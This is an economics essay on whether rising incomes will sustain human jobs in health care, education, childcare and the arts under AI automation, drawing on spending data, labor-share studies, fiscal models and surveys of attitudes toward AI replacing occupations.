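These comparisons do not isolate the effect of income, because richer households also tend to have more members and more earners, and fewer of them are retired. The data are also noisy. Average spending on entertainment rose by 13.2% in 2025, to $4,084, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the increase was not statistically significant.

We can learn little from the survey about demand for a doctor's or nurse's time, because most household spending on health care goes to insurance. Of the $6,470 that the average household spent in 2025, $4,310 went to insurance, $1,260 to medical services and $900 to drugs and supplies. National accounts are a better guide to what the money buys, because they include what insurers and governments pay. In 2024, about 31% of national health spending went to hospitals, about 21% to physicians and clinics,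 and 9% to prescription drugs. But hospital spending covers buildings and equipment as well as staff.

### Education and childcare

The elasticity of 2.2 for education is too high to take literally. The same calculation for 2023 gives 1.8, and comparing the poorest and richest fifths in 2024 gives only 1.2. The poorest fifth includes many students, which is probably why it spends more on education than the middle fifth. All these figures are still above one, however, which is consistent with Aguiar and Bils.

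It is less clear whether the money buys teaching. Much of it is tuition for colleges and private schools, which also covers buildings, administration and, in some cases, a prestigious name. Spending on private tutors would be a better test of demand for human teachers, but the broad category does not separate it out. And since governments pay for most schooling, we can't infer from wealthy parents' willingness to pay for private school whether a richer electorate would vote for smaller classes.

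Spending on care for children and for older or disabled relatives, which the survey calls "personal services", is easier to interpret because most of the money pays for someone's time. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* series, households in the third tenth of the income distribution, counting from the bottom, spent an average of $123 a year on it between 2014 and 2018. Households in the eighth tenth spent $504, and those in the ninth spent $881.

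The ninth tenth therefore spent about seven times as much as the third. But in 2024, the richest fifth of households spent only three times as much in total as the second-poorest fifth. If the ninth tenth's total spending was also three times the third's, the elasticity would be about 1.8.

Part of this gap arises because having two working parents both raises a family's income and creates a need for childcare. A retired couple with little income needs none. If AI made families richer while reducing the hours they worked, some parents would need less childcare, even if they could afford more. Paid care is probably a luxury good, but these figures likely overstate how strongly demand for it would respond to income that people did not have to work for.

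### Live entertainment and the arts

Most spending on entertainment does not go to performers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, households in the eighth income decile spent an average of $4,666 on entertainment in 2024, of which $1,228 (about a quarter) went to fees and admissions. Much of the rest went to televisions, subscriptions, toys, pets and hobby equipment.

Spending on fees and admissions rises faster with income than spending on entertainment as a whole. Households with incomes of $50,000 to $69,999 spent $413 on fees and admissions in 2024, and those with incomes of $150,000 to $199,999 spent $1,406. Using the middle of each income range, the elasticity is about 1.1. The same calculation gives between 1.1 and 1.4 for every year since 2020, though closed venues distorted the 2020 figure. These elasticities are measured against income, which makes it harder for them to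 exceed one. On the same basis, the elasticity for entertainment as a whole was only 0.8.

The spending is also concentrated among the rich. ICPSR, a social science data archive, reports in *Infographics* that the richest fifth paid for 54% of all fees and admissions in 2018, and the poorest fifth for 6%. For comparison, the richest fifth accounted for 38% of total household spending in 2024, and the poorest for 9%.

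There is also some causal evidence. To check that their method could detect a luxury, Acemoglu and colleagues applied it to goods such as recreation and found income elasticities above one. The oil booms thus raised recreation spending proportionately more than income, while raising hospital spending proportionately less in the same places and years.

Both "recreation" and "fees and admissions" cover more than the live arts, though. "Fees and admissions" includes club memberships and cinema tickets, which buy a recording, as well as sports events and recreational lessons, which do depend on people. A concert may well have a higher elasticity than a cinema ticket, but data for such broad categories can't confirm it.

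### Which of these services are luxuries

| Service | Luxury? | Estimated elasticity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, for a household with given insurance | No | 0.2–0.4 | High |
| Health care, when a region gets richer | Probably not | About 0.7 | Moderate; one study, mostly of hospitals |
| Health care, when a whole country gets richer | Unclear | From below 1 to well above it | Low |
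| Education that households pay for | Yes | 1.2–2.2 | Fairly high for tuition, low for teaching itself |
| Paid care for children and relatives | Probably | Above 1, perhaps 1.8 | Moderate; working hours confuse the comparison |
| Entertainment admissions and fees | Yes | 1.1–1.4 | Fairly high for the category, lower for live performance |

Entertainment and education, the clearest luxuries, together account for only 6.9% of the average American household's spending, and some of that pays for things like televisions and college buildings rather than people's work. If both had an elasticity of 1.5, a doubling of total spending would raise their combined share to only 9.8%.

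Health care spending is large enough to outweigh that gain. If income doubled, health care would fall from 18% of GDP to about 15% at the oil study's central estimate of 0.72, but rise to nearly 20% at the upper limit of 1.13. Hall and Jones's model implies a much larger increase. The first premise is therefore reasonably secure for education and entertainment, but whether it holds for all these services combined depends mostly on health care, where the evidence is weakest.

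## From spending on a service to jobs and wages in it

Care, teaching and the arts can take a growing share of spending while the people who work in them receive a shrinking share of income. Workers' earnings from a service equal the spending on it multiplied by its labor share. If a service's budget share rises from 20% to 24.6% when incomes double, and its labor share stays at 60%, its workers' share of total income rises from 12% to 14.8%. If AI cuts the labor share to 40%, their share of total income falls to 9.8%. The labor share must be at least 49% for them to keep their 12%.

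Workers may still earn more in total. A household that spent $16,000 on the service paid $9,600 of that to workers. After the change it pays them about $15,800, or 64% more. The number of jobs then depends on pay per worker. If pay doubles along with other incomes, the service employs 18% fewer people than before, but if pay rises by only 50%, it employs 9% more.

### How much of the price reaches workers

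A hospital buys drugs, software and laundry, and part of what it pays for them becomes wages in other industries. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, therefore calculates labor shares for the whole supply chain:

labor share = v × (labor share of the seller's own income) + (1 − v) × (average labor share of the inputs it buys)

v is the share of the price that the seller keeps after paying suppliers. If a hospital keeps 60 cents of each dollar and pays 85% of that to its staff, they receive 51 cents. If 55% of the 40 cents it spends on inputs also ends up with workers, that adds 22 cents, so the hospital's labor share is 73%. Because suppliers have suppliers of their own, Hubmer solves the equations for all US industries at once, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others, which are published every five years.

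Hubmer then matched the labor shares to the Consumer Expenditure Survey and estimated an income elasticity for each spending category. The averages for 1982 to 2012 come from Hubmer's *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023).

| Category | Labor share | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 79% | 1.43 |
| Health care and social assistance | 75% | 1.35 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 71% | 1.68 |
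| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 66% | 1.97 |
| Utilities | 43% | 0.70 |
| Housing | 17% | 0.46 |
| All consumption | 58% | 1.00 |

This is good evidence for the second premise. A dollar spent on education, health care or the arts pays for more work than the average dollar. Hubmer's figure for the arts is higher than Trammell's estimate of about half, which covers only wages within the sector. Hubmer also counts the pay of suppliers' workers and part of what the self-employed earn.

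The elasticity of 1.35 for health care is higher than the household estimates reported earlier, but it measures something different. It covers only what families pay out of pocket, excludes households headed by someone over 65, and includes childcare.

### Richer buyers against cheaper machines

Because richer households favor labor-intensive services, a larger share of their spending ends up as wages. In an earlier version of the article, Hubmer (2018) estimated that this share was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. If people's tastes stay the same as they get richer, economic growth should raise the national labor share.

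This income effect depends on three numbers for each category: its budget share, how far its elasticity is from one, and how far its labor share is from the average. Multiplying the three numbers for each category and adding up the products gives the change in the national labor share for each unit of growth. With the supplement's averages for 22 categories, 10% growth raises the labor share by about half a percentage point.

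Over half of that comes from housing. Rent pays for very little work and takes a smaller share of the budget as people get richer, which leaves a larger share for everything else. Education, health care and the arts together contribute only about 8% of the effect, or about 22% if the weights include the health care that insurers and governments pay for. Hubmer still finds that richer households favour labor-intensive goods when he leaves out housing or any other single sector.

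A general shift from manufacturing to services would not produce this effect either. When Hubmer divides consumption into only those two groups, the income effect almost disappears because their average labor shares are similar.

Yet the US labor share fell after about 1980. Hubmer attributes this to cheaper equipment and software, whose prices fell relative to consumer prices by 3.3% a year before 1982 and by 6.3% a year afterwards. Labor shares fell most for the goods that take the most equipment to produce. From this pattern he estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 1.4. Because this is above one, when machines get cheaper, firms buy so many more that machines make up a larger share of costs.

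Hubmer's 2018 version uses a model to separate the two forces. The table gives the change in the national labor share in percentage points.

| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replacing labor with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Income effect | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Consumers switching to cheaper goods | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 |

The income effect added about 0.13 points a year in both periods, while the loss to machines grew from 0.11 to 0.32 points a year. The published supplement extends the data to 2012 without using the model. Changes in what people bought raised the labor share of consumption by 3.0 points, and falling labor shares within individual goods and services lowered it by 8.5.

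The main weakness is using differences between households in a single year to explain changes over time. Rich and poor families may differ in taste as well as income, and the link between income and labor-intensive spending weakens by a fifth when Hubmer controls for education and occupation. A commenter on Imas's essay, apparently Trammell, interprets the same results as a sign of what new products can do. Still, without the income effect, the model fits the historical record much worse, because its labor share falls long before 1980.

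AI would strengthen the income effect by raising growth and speed up the replacement of labor by making machines cheaper. The labor share falls if the cost of machines drops fast enough relative to the growth in incomes, as it did after 1982.

Labor shares outside manufacturing fell by about 1.4 percentage points a decade between 1982 and 2007. At that rate, a drop from 60% to 40% would take more than 140 years. The example at the start of this section therefore assumes that AI will change services much faster than computers did, which is possible if AI can do the work itself.

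### Which workers gain

Rising incomes seem to create jobs for both high-skill and low-skill workers, because the services people buy more of as they get richer employ many professionals and many low-skill workers, but fewer people in between. Comin and colleagues estimate that in the United States between 1980 and 2016, this shift in spending explains 26% of the increase in high-skill workers' share of all hours worked and 51% of the increase in low-skill workers' share. Their estimates for wages, given earlier, are larger. About a quarter of the total effect comes from widening income gaps between households rather than from higher average income, so growth that mainly benefits the rich can also create service jobs.

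The wage estimates are open to dispute. *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, also describes demand moving workers between occupations, but it attributes changes in relative wages since 1980 to changes in the distribution of workers' productivity rather than to changes in relative demand. The evidence that richer customers create jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise the relative pay of the people they hire.

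### If workers lose their income

The third premise requires customers who can pay. In a simplified version of the collapse in demand that Imas has described, workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital, who already have all the goods they want, spend a fixed amount. Then:

total spending = owners' spending / (1 − labor share)

If owners spend $40 and the labor share is 60%, total spending is $100, of which workers earn and spend $60. If AI halves the labor share to 30% and owners still spend $40, total spending falls to about $57, because each dollar owners spend now leads to less spending by workers. This happens even though the economy could produce more than before. Owners would have to spend $70 to bring the total back to $100.

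Imas replies that owners will keep wanting things that others cannot have, and so will move their spending toward human services, which he calls a "release valve" for the economy. This would keep owners spending and also raise the labor share, because human services pass on more of their income to workers. Suppose human services pay 75% of their income to workers and automated industries pay 20%. If human services made up 40% of spending, the labor share would be 42%, and owners would need to spend only $58 to keep total spending at $100.

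The reply works only if the things that owners compete for require human work. A beachfront plot and a painting by an artist who died centuries ago are also exclusive, but buying either employs almost nobody. Imas acknowledges that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a lot of income, and that time limits how much even a rich person can consume.

The collapse argument is also incomplete, because owners who don't spend their income usually lend or invest it, and that money can pay for houses, factories and data centres. Total spending collapses only if investment doesn't make up for the missing consumption. A less severe failure seems more likely, in which total spending holds up but comes mostly from the rich, as spending on entertainment admissions already does. A music teacher may then find enough pupils, while most families can no longer afford lessons.

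### When governments pay

Taxes pay for most schooling and much health care, so demand for these services depends on public budgets as well as household incomes. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled how automation would affect those budgets in the European Union.

The model economy has a private sector and a public-service sector, which covers education, health, social work, public administration and defence. In the 2023 data, public services make up 18.3% of the economy. Workers receive 77.6% of the income in public services and 46.1% in the private sector. Governments take 37.0% of labor income in tax but 19.6% of capital income.

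In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Each automated task initially costs 20% less than it did with a worker. The researchers compare the effects when governments let public services grow in line with demand and when they keep the quantity of services fixed. The table gives these effects in euros per €100 of value added, a measure of the size of the economy.

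| | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of services, including lost consumption tax | +€0.09 | −€2.45 |
| Revenue lost as income shifts from labor to capital | +€0.79 | +€0.91 |
| Change in the deficit | +€0.87 | −€1.54 |
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |

Most of the increase in the deficit comes from tax revenue growing more slowly than the economy. Automation moves about €4.50 of every €100 from labor to capital, and each euro that moves brings in 17.4 cents less in tax, a loss of 79 cents per €100.

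The cost disease adds little, because wages rise by only 2.8% and machines also take over some public-service tasks. A unit of public services therefore becomes 1.5% more expensive relative to private goods. People cut back slightly on public services, so the share of the economy that goes to these services is almost unchanged.

Automating public services as fast as the private sector makes the deficit slightly worse if services follow demand, at €0.92. The extra output raises demand for services, but all the extra income goes to capital, which governments tax less. If services stay fixed, the same automation saves money.

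Governments could take a middle course and expand public services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit. Automation can therefore pay for more care and schooling, but not as much as people would want. If governments did not expand public services such as schools and hospitals at all, private consumption would rise by 17%.

In the model, public services employ 27% of workers at the start. Their share rises to 29% if services follow demand and falls to 26% if they stay fixed. Even if services follow demand, public-service workers receive a slightly smaller share of all income, 13.8% instead of 14.2%. Public services gain jobs relative to other sectors because workers in those sectors lose more of their income share to machines.

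These results are sensitive to several assumptions:

- **Demand.** In the model, people want public services in proportion to their income. With an income elasticity of 1.3, a rough extension of the calculation puts the increase in the deficit at about €1.60 instead of €0.87. If the first premise is right, the third therefore becomes harder to satisfy.
- **Cash benefits.** The main results let pensions and other benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments tie them to wages or prices instead, they save €1.50 to €2.00, which more than covers the gap. Pensioners would then fall behind everyone else.
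- **Foreign owners.** If foreign investors own all the new capital and pay tax on it only at home, the deficit rises by €2.90 under either policy. If governments tax that capital where firms use it, the increase is €0.80 or less.
- **Unemployment.** The model has none, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

The effect also varies between countries, from €0.41 in Luxembourg to €1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because they differ in how much more heavily they tax labor than capital. Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that an automated economy could afford human care and teaching, but that countries would probably have to raise taxes, restrain cash benefits or accept slower growth in services. Bastani and colleagues do not predict what governments will do.

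### Jobs in these services today

Health care has recently been the main source of new jobs in the United States. It added 46,000 in November 2025, after averaging 39,000 a month over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total employment had barely changed since April 2025, so the rest of the economy must have lost jobs on balance.

Other rich countries had a similar pattern. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that between the end of 2023 and September 2025, employment in health and social care grew three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. The sector's share of jobs was approaching 14–15%. Growth in the euro area was weaker.

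The latest American figures are less encouraging. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and health care was among the sectors that grew, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In November total employment fell by 6,000, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in every major industry. Wage growth across the economy was also weak, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A single month proves little, particularly since the government had just revised its September and October figures down by 78,000 jobs.

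Haver Analytics attributes the growth in health and social care mainly to ageing populations and to backlogs left by the pandemic. In the United States, ageing alone looks too slow to explain the growth. An older population was estimated earlier to raise health spending per person by 7%, but at recent rates of ageing that would take more than a decade, or roughly half a percent a year. Health care employment is growing by about 2.6% a year, with 39,000 new jobs a month added to a workforce of about 18 million, so on these numbers ageing explains perhaps a fifth of the growth. Its contribution may be larger, because the very old need a lot of home help and nursing, which take more labor per dollar than most treatment.

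Most of the rest also depends on insurers and governments, which pay for most treatment. Job counts don't separate publicly funded jobs from private ones, so they can't show how much of the growth came from public money. They are also a poor test of whether people choose more human care as they get richer, because patients rarely pay the full price.

Payroll figures are even less informative about teaching and the arts. They count public-school teachers as government employees, and the number of these teachers depends on school budgets and the number of children. They also leave out the self-employed, including many musicians and artists.

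Imas puts US employment in education, care, hospitality and various local services at nearly 50 million, a large part of the workforce. But the figure covers whole sectors, so it includes hospital billing clerks and hotel cleaners as well as nurses and teachers.

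## What it takes for a machine to replace a person in a service

Few patients would pay extra for a human billing clerk, though many might for a human nurse. Whether machines will replace people in care, teaching and the arts depends on why people rather than machines do each part of the work today, and whether that reason would still hold if AI improved.

A machine substitutes for a human provider if buyers whose incomes haven't changed pay for fewer hours of human work when the machine gets cheaper or better. It doesn't have to do the same work as the person. Cinema can draw audiences away from the theatre even though a film is not a live play. Nor does a machine that can do the same work always substitute for a person, since a player piano can play a tune without any pianist losing a job.

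### Tasks, jobs and products

A machine can take over some of the tasks in a job, the whole job, or the customers.

In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes a job with ten tasks, of which AI automates nine. Suppose the job is a doctor's and each task takes six minutes per patient. With nine tasks automated, the doctor spends six minutes on each patient instead of an hour, and can see ten times as many. Employment falls unless patients want at least ten times as many appointments. If they want three times as many, only three doctors are needed for every ten before, even though every patient still sees a doctor.

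An employer does not always gain by automating part of a job. In the same interview, Trammell cites a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a machine does nine-tenths of a job, but less well than a person. The loss of quality can outweigh the savings, so the employer may leave all of the work to the person. Trammell expects the same reasoning to apply in reverse once AI does most of a job faster and better than any human. Having a human do the last tenth may then slow the whole job or lower its quality.

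Machines could take over the telephone operator's whole job because callers wanted a connection and did not mind how they got it. Even so, Imas says, replacing the operators took about 20 years after the technology existed, and many of them ended up in lower-paid work.

A machine can also take customers from a human service without performing that service. Trammell's Forethought essay draws an analogy to Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept inventing drinks that people liked too. None of these had to taste exactly like Coke. Similarly, people spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. An experiment that compares a human service with a machine's copy of it can't detect this kind of competition.

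### Why a person may still be needed

The simplest reason to employ a person is that machines cannot do the task, or cannot do it reliably enough. Better AI removes this reason, although physical tasks also need better robots.

Law or liability may also require a person. Imas points out that someone who hires a lawyer is paying partly for a person or firm to take responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules keep humans in some jobs whatever machines can do. These rules can stay in force as AI improves, but society gives up more by keeping them. Trammell considers them "transitional", because he expects political systems run by AI to become more efficient and outcompete the others. He gives no timescale, and a rule that lasts another 30 years would still protect workers for most of a career.

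Finally, the buyer may value having a person provide the service. A better machine leaves this preference intact, but the buyer gives up more by acting on it. Trammell argues that rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis would not take an Uber even if it were free, because the ride takes up their time either way. Someone could likewise value human musicians but spend every evening on more exciting machine-made entertainment.

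The preference for human providers might also fade. Imas mentions the argument that people will get used to AI therapists and come to consider them better. He replies that evolution may favour people who want human company, since they are more likely to find a partner and have children. He calls this an open question. Even if he is right, natural selection takes many generations, so it would do little to protect therapists' jobs this century.

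A job may need a person for more than one reason. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) gives the example of a therapist, who provides a human presence and also bears legal responsibility. If the law stopped requiring a licensed human, some clients would switch to a machine and others would stay. While the requirement stands, nobody can tell from employment figures how many would switch.

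### The relational sector and human-intrinsic goods

Imas's relational sector and Trammell's human-intrinsic goods both depend on the buyer's preference. A service fits either definition if the buyer would pay less for it when a machine performed it just as well as a person, because no human was involved. Work that buyers would pay the same for either way is merely hard to automate. Imas compares workers who do it to horses, which people stopped using once something else could pull the load, because they cared only about the result.

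The economists Imas and Trammell disagree about which services are human-intrinsic, meaning that people value them partly because a human provides them. Imas includes nursing and teaching. Trammell says nursing, teaching and haircutting have stayed human mainly because human minds and hands have been so much more capable than machines. His examples of human-intrinsic goods are mostly performances and sport.

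Imas also counts whole jobs as relational. In his example, AI handles a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, while the doctor still delivers the diagnosis and offers support. If patients pay more because a person does those two things, he places the entire job in the relational sector. This makes the sector look larger than the amount of work that customers want a person to do. A doctor who spends a fifth of the day with patients counts as one relational worker, even though patients may not care who does the other four-fifths.

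He proposes to measure the preference task by task with a conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in price and other features. Researchers can then calculate how much people would pay for each feature. One version of the service would be fully automated, and another would keep a human in a single task. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for a medical appointment, assuming that the machine costs almost nothing.

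| Task that a person keeps | Extra the patient would pay | Cost of the person's time | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in insurance forms | $0 | $20 | Machine |
| Interpreting a scan | $5 | $30 | Machine |
| Delivering the diagnosis | $40 | $25 | Person |

A preference for people therefore isn't enough to keep them employed. Patients in this example would pay $5 for a human to interpret the scan, but the human costs $30. If wages and incomes double, having a human deliver the diagnosis will cost $50, and people will keep that task only if patients are willing to pay at least that much. In the long run, what people will pay for the human element has to grow about as fast as wages.

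Imas says economists do not have these data. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used a conjoint experiment on a related question, and 77% of 1,911 respondents chose hiring processes with human involvement more often than those run by AI alone. But job applicants are not customers, and the 77% is a rough figure because each respondent made only eight choices. People may also place no value on human involvement. In the market experiment *Creative destruction* (2026), buyers preferred AI-designed games even when they knew no human had helped make them.

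The test cannot cover products that do not exist yet, a limit Imas accepts when Patel raises it. A patient can say what a human diagnosis is worth today, but not what it will be worth once a drug can prevent the disease.

### What Ozimek's cases show

In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Ozimek looks for jobs that people still do even though machines could have taken them over long ago, and infers that customers must want a person to do them. This inference holds only if a machine could do the whole job.

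The player piano comes close to a live pianist, because it plays a real piano in the same room. Yet hotels and bars kept hiring pianists, and player pianos have almost disappeared. Ozimek acknowledges that recordings have been a more serious competitor, but he says the United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850.

In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that the number of musicians has grown only about 2.5-fold since 1900, while the population has grown more than 4.5-fold. The census counted 76.2 million people in 1900 and 331.4 million in 2020, a 4.3-fold increase, so the reader slightly overstates population growth, but the objection still holds. On these figures, the number of musicians per 10,000 people fell from about 10 to about 6. The musician count is less certain than the population count, because the 1900 census put musicians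 and music teachers in one category. If the modern figure leaves out teachers, the number of performers per person fell by less.

Americans became many times richer over the same period. If live music were a luxury and demand for live musicians depended only on income, we would expect musicians to have become a growing share of the population. Ozimek has shown that an occupation can survive automation, but the optimists' argument requires the occupation to grow faster than the rest of the economy.

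Musicians accompanied silent films in cinemas until synchronised sound arrived with *The Jazz Singer* in 1927. The Music Defense League, which musicians set up in response, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", but cinemas stopped hiring them anyway. Audiences had come for the film, and the music was only one part of it. Recordings replaced the accompaniment, and sound films also drew customers away by offering the actors' voices, which no accompanist could supply. The same pianist might have kept a job in a hotel bar, so a preference for people depends on the particular service rather than the occupation.

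Waiters are a weaker case than Ozimek suggests. Tablets for ordering and paying reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and are now in thousands of restaurants, yet the country still has 1.9 million waiters. He writes that, on paper, the job "has been fully automated for over a decade." But a tablet cannot carry plates, clear a table or deal with a cold meal, so restaurants may keep waiters simply because they have no machine for these tasks. His better evidence is that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often employ extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine. Their customers seem to be paying for attention, although they are also paying for better food and a nicer room.

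Self-checkout is even weaker evidence about what machines can replace, because it shifts much of the cashier's work to customers, who scan and bag their shopping without pay. Many people may prefer a cashier because they would rather not do that work. Ozimek notes that 3.2 million cashiers remain, but a robot that scanned and bagged everything would be a much better test of whether shoppers want a human.

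His example from the art market has a different problem. A supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery, and the owner was unhappy although it was a perfect visual copy. But the forger was also human, and the buyer had paid for a Picasso. The example therefore doesn't show that buyers will pay more for an unknown painter's work than for a machine's.

Imas's main example is Starbucks. He writes that the company automated more of its coffee-making and tried to run its cafés with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that ceramic cups, better seating and handwritten notes from staff had persuaded more people to sit down and stay. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much the baristas mattered. More staff may also mean shorter queues, which customers would welcome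 from a machine as well. *The Interpersonal Economy*, an older essay by Apricitas, argues that people visit coffee shops for the shop and the barista, not for the coffee. Even if that is true, a machine could serve them in the same shop.

### Jobs that people think AI should not do

In the largest occupational survey to cover AI that does not exist yet, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents said whether AI should take over an occupation, first given what it can do now and then if it outperformed humans at a much lower cost. Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance and would probably fade as AI improved.

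*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) explains how Friis and Riley identified resistance to automation that would not fade as AI improved. Respondents rated statements such as that a job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI becomes. Friis and Riley averaged seven such ratings into a score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval of its average score lay entirely above 4. About 12% of occupations met this standard. Search Engine Journal reports that these included clergy, childcare workers and athletes, while search marketing scored only 2.31. Therapists were also among the occupations where people rejected AI on principle.

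Another 42% of occupations had intervals that included 4, which Friis and Riley interpret as ambivalence. But each respondent rated only ten occupations, so each occupation received about 25 ratings. With so few ratings, an interval can include 4 even if most Americans have a clear view.

The results support Imas on childcare and therapy but count against Ozimek on cashiers, whom the study lists among the workers people would accept replacing even before AI is good enough. 12% of occupations could account for far more or less than 12% of jobs, because the study gives an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions.

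Moral disapproval is also different from a customer's preference. Parents who think AI childcare is wrong might still use it if it cost a tenth as much as a nursery, but voters who share their view could ban it. A ban would protect childcare workers' jobs even when parents wanted the machine. Economists use the term "repugnance" for the widespread disapproval that keeps trades such as organ sales off-limits, even though some people would gladly buy and sell.

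These attitudes may change as people's view of AI does. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, care workers and religious workers. People feared AI more in an occupation when they thought it lacked the psychological traits the work required. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents who trusted AI agents more also wanted to hand over more of their tasks. Both results suggest that some objections that sound like principles depend on what people believe AI is like, though neither proves that better AI would change people's minds.

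People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Friis and Riley's study, clergy were among the occupations people wanted to keep off-limits to AI. Yet in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated relying on AI for spiritual guidance about as acceptable as letting it choose one's thesis topic. Someone who would hate to see a machine lead a funeral may still see no harm in asking a chatbot for advice.

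Asking about whole occupations misses such differences. Downes and her co-authors interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own work, and they would use AI for some tasks but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution".

### Rating tasks by their need for a person

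Several researchers have tried to score work by how much it needs a human. The best-known attempt is EPOCH, by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT. The letters stand for five groups of human capabilities: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. MIT Sloan's examples of work that needs empathy are social work and education, and its examples for presence are nursing and journalism.

EPOCH mixes two reasons for employing a person: AI's technical limits and customers' preference for human service. *The Limits of AI in Financial Services* (2025) explains that Loaiza and Rigobon looked for capabilities that AI will never be able to replace. Better AI could overcome the technical limits they list, such as having little data or having to extrapolate far beyond it. Another limit is that the customer wants a relationship rather than a recommendation, which better AI might not change.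 We therefore can't tell from a high EPOCH score whether people would still be employed in a job if a machine could do it well.

Evidence on where companies already use AI is ambiguous in the same way. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) found no recorded AI applications for activities such as authorising and assigning work. It suggests human preferences, accountability and organisational norms as possible explanations, but the absence of recorded applications cannot show which is right.

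Other scores depend on weights that their designers simply chose. *When Not to Automate* (2026) bases 60% of a role's relational score on the type of contact and 40% on whether customers expect a human. In-person contact counts as 1.0 and phone contact as 0.5, while expecting a human counts as 0.8 and not expecting one as 0.2. Before rescaling, a therapist who works by phone and whose clients expect a human scores 0.62. A cashier who works in person and whose customers do not expect a human scores 0.68, so the formula ranks the cashier's work as more relational than the therapist's.

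Many studies of this kind rely on O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and working conditions in each occupation. Imas calls it "super low quality" and says it is rarely updated. The findings also depend on how researchers combine its entries. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) uses 21 entries to test, across 754 occupations, whether AI mainly affects unpleasant jobs. The answer depended partly on whether "dull" meant repetitive work, work with little freedom to make decisions, or both.

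Yu concludes that we need separate evidence about workers' preferences to learn which work people want to automate. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and found that they were positive about automating 46% of the tasks. But a nurse may be glad to hand over a task that patients want a nurse to do. O*NET can be used to measure how often nurses talk to patients, but it doesn't include how much patients would pay to keep talking to a nurse.

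## Whether people pay more for a human provider

The human premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay for the same product or service because a person provides it. Only an experiment can show how much extra a patient would pay to keep talking to a nurse, and economists have so far run such experiments mostly on cheaper things, such as art prints, short stories and computer games. Many people say they would pay a premium, but when they have to spend real money, it is sometimes large and sometimes too small to detect.

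### How to measure willingness to pay

Asking people what they would pay is unreliable because they don't have to pay the amount they name. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked survey respondents what they would pay for an AI to do various tasks, and the median answer was $10 while the highest was $200,000. Charging buyers the price they name doesn't work either, because they then have a reason to name a low one.

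Most of the experiments below use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The buyer states a maximum price, and a random draw then sets the actual price. If the actual price is below the maximum, the buyer pays the actual price and gets the product. Otherwise the buyer keeps the money and doesn't get the product. The table shows the outcomes for a buyer who values a game at 40 cents.

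| Price drawn | Buyer states 20 cents | Buyer states 40 cents | Buyer states 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Gains 30 cents | Gains 30 cents | Gains 30 cents |
| 30 cents | Misses a gain of 10 cents | Gains 10 cents | Gains 10 cents |
| 50 cents | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Loses 10 cents |
| 70 cents | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

Buyers do best by stating what the game is really worth to them, because their answer determines whether they get it but not how much they pay.

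*Valuing AI Art* (2026) is a plan for auctioning art prints and mugs with labels that tell bidders whether the picture or poem came from a human or an AI. Bidders compete in groups of four, with £12 each to spend. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which gives everyone a reason to bid what the item is worth to them. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first discard images whose origin people can guess. They then match each human image with an AI image that people value about equally when they don't know who made either, so any remaining difference in the bids should come from the label.

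Participants in such experiments usually spend a small sum the experimenter gave them, so we can learn little from their bids about purchases as large as a year of nursing care.

### What people say and what they pay

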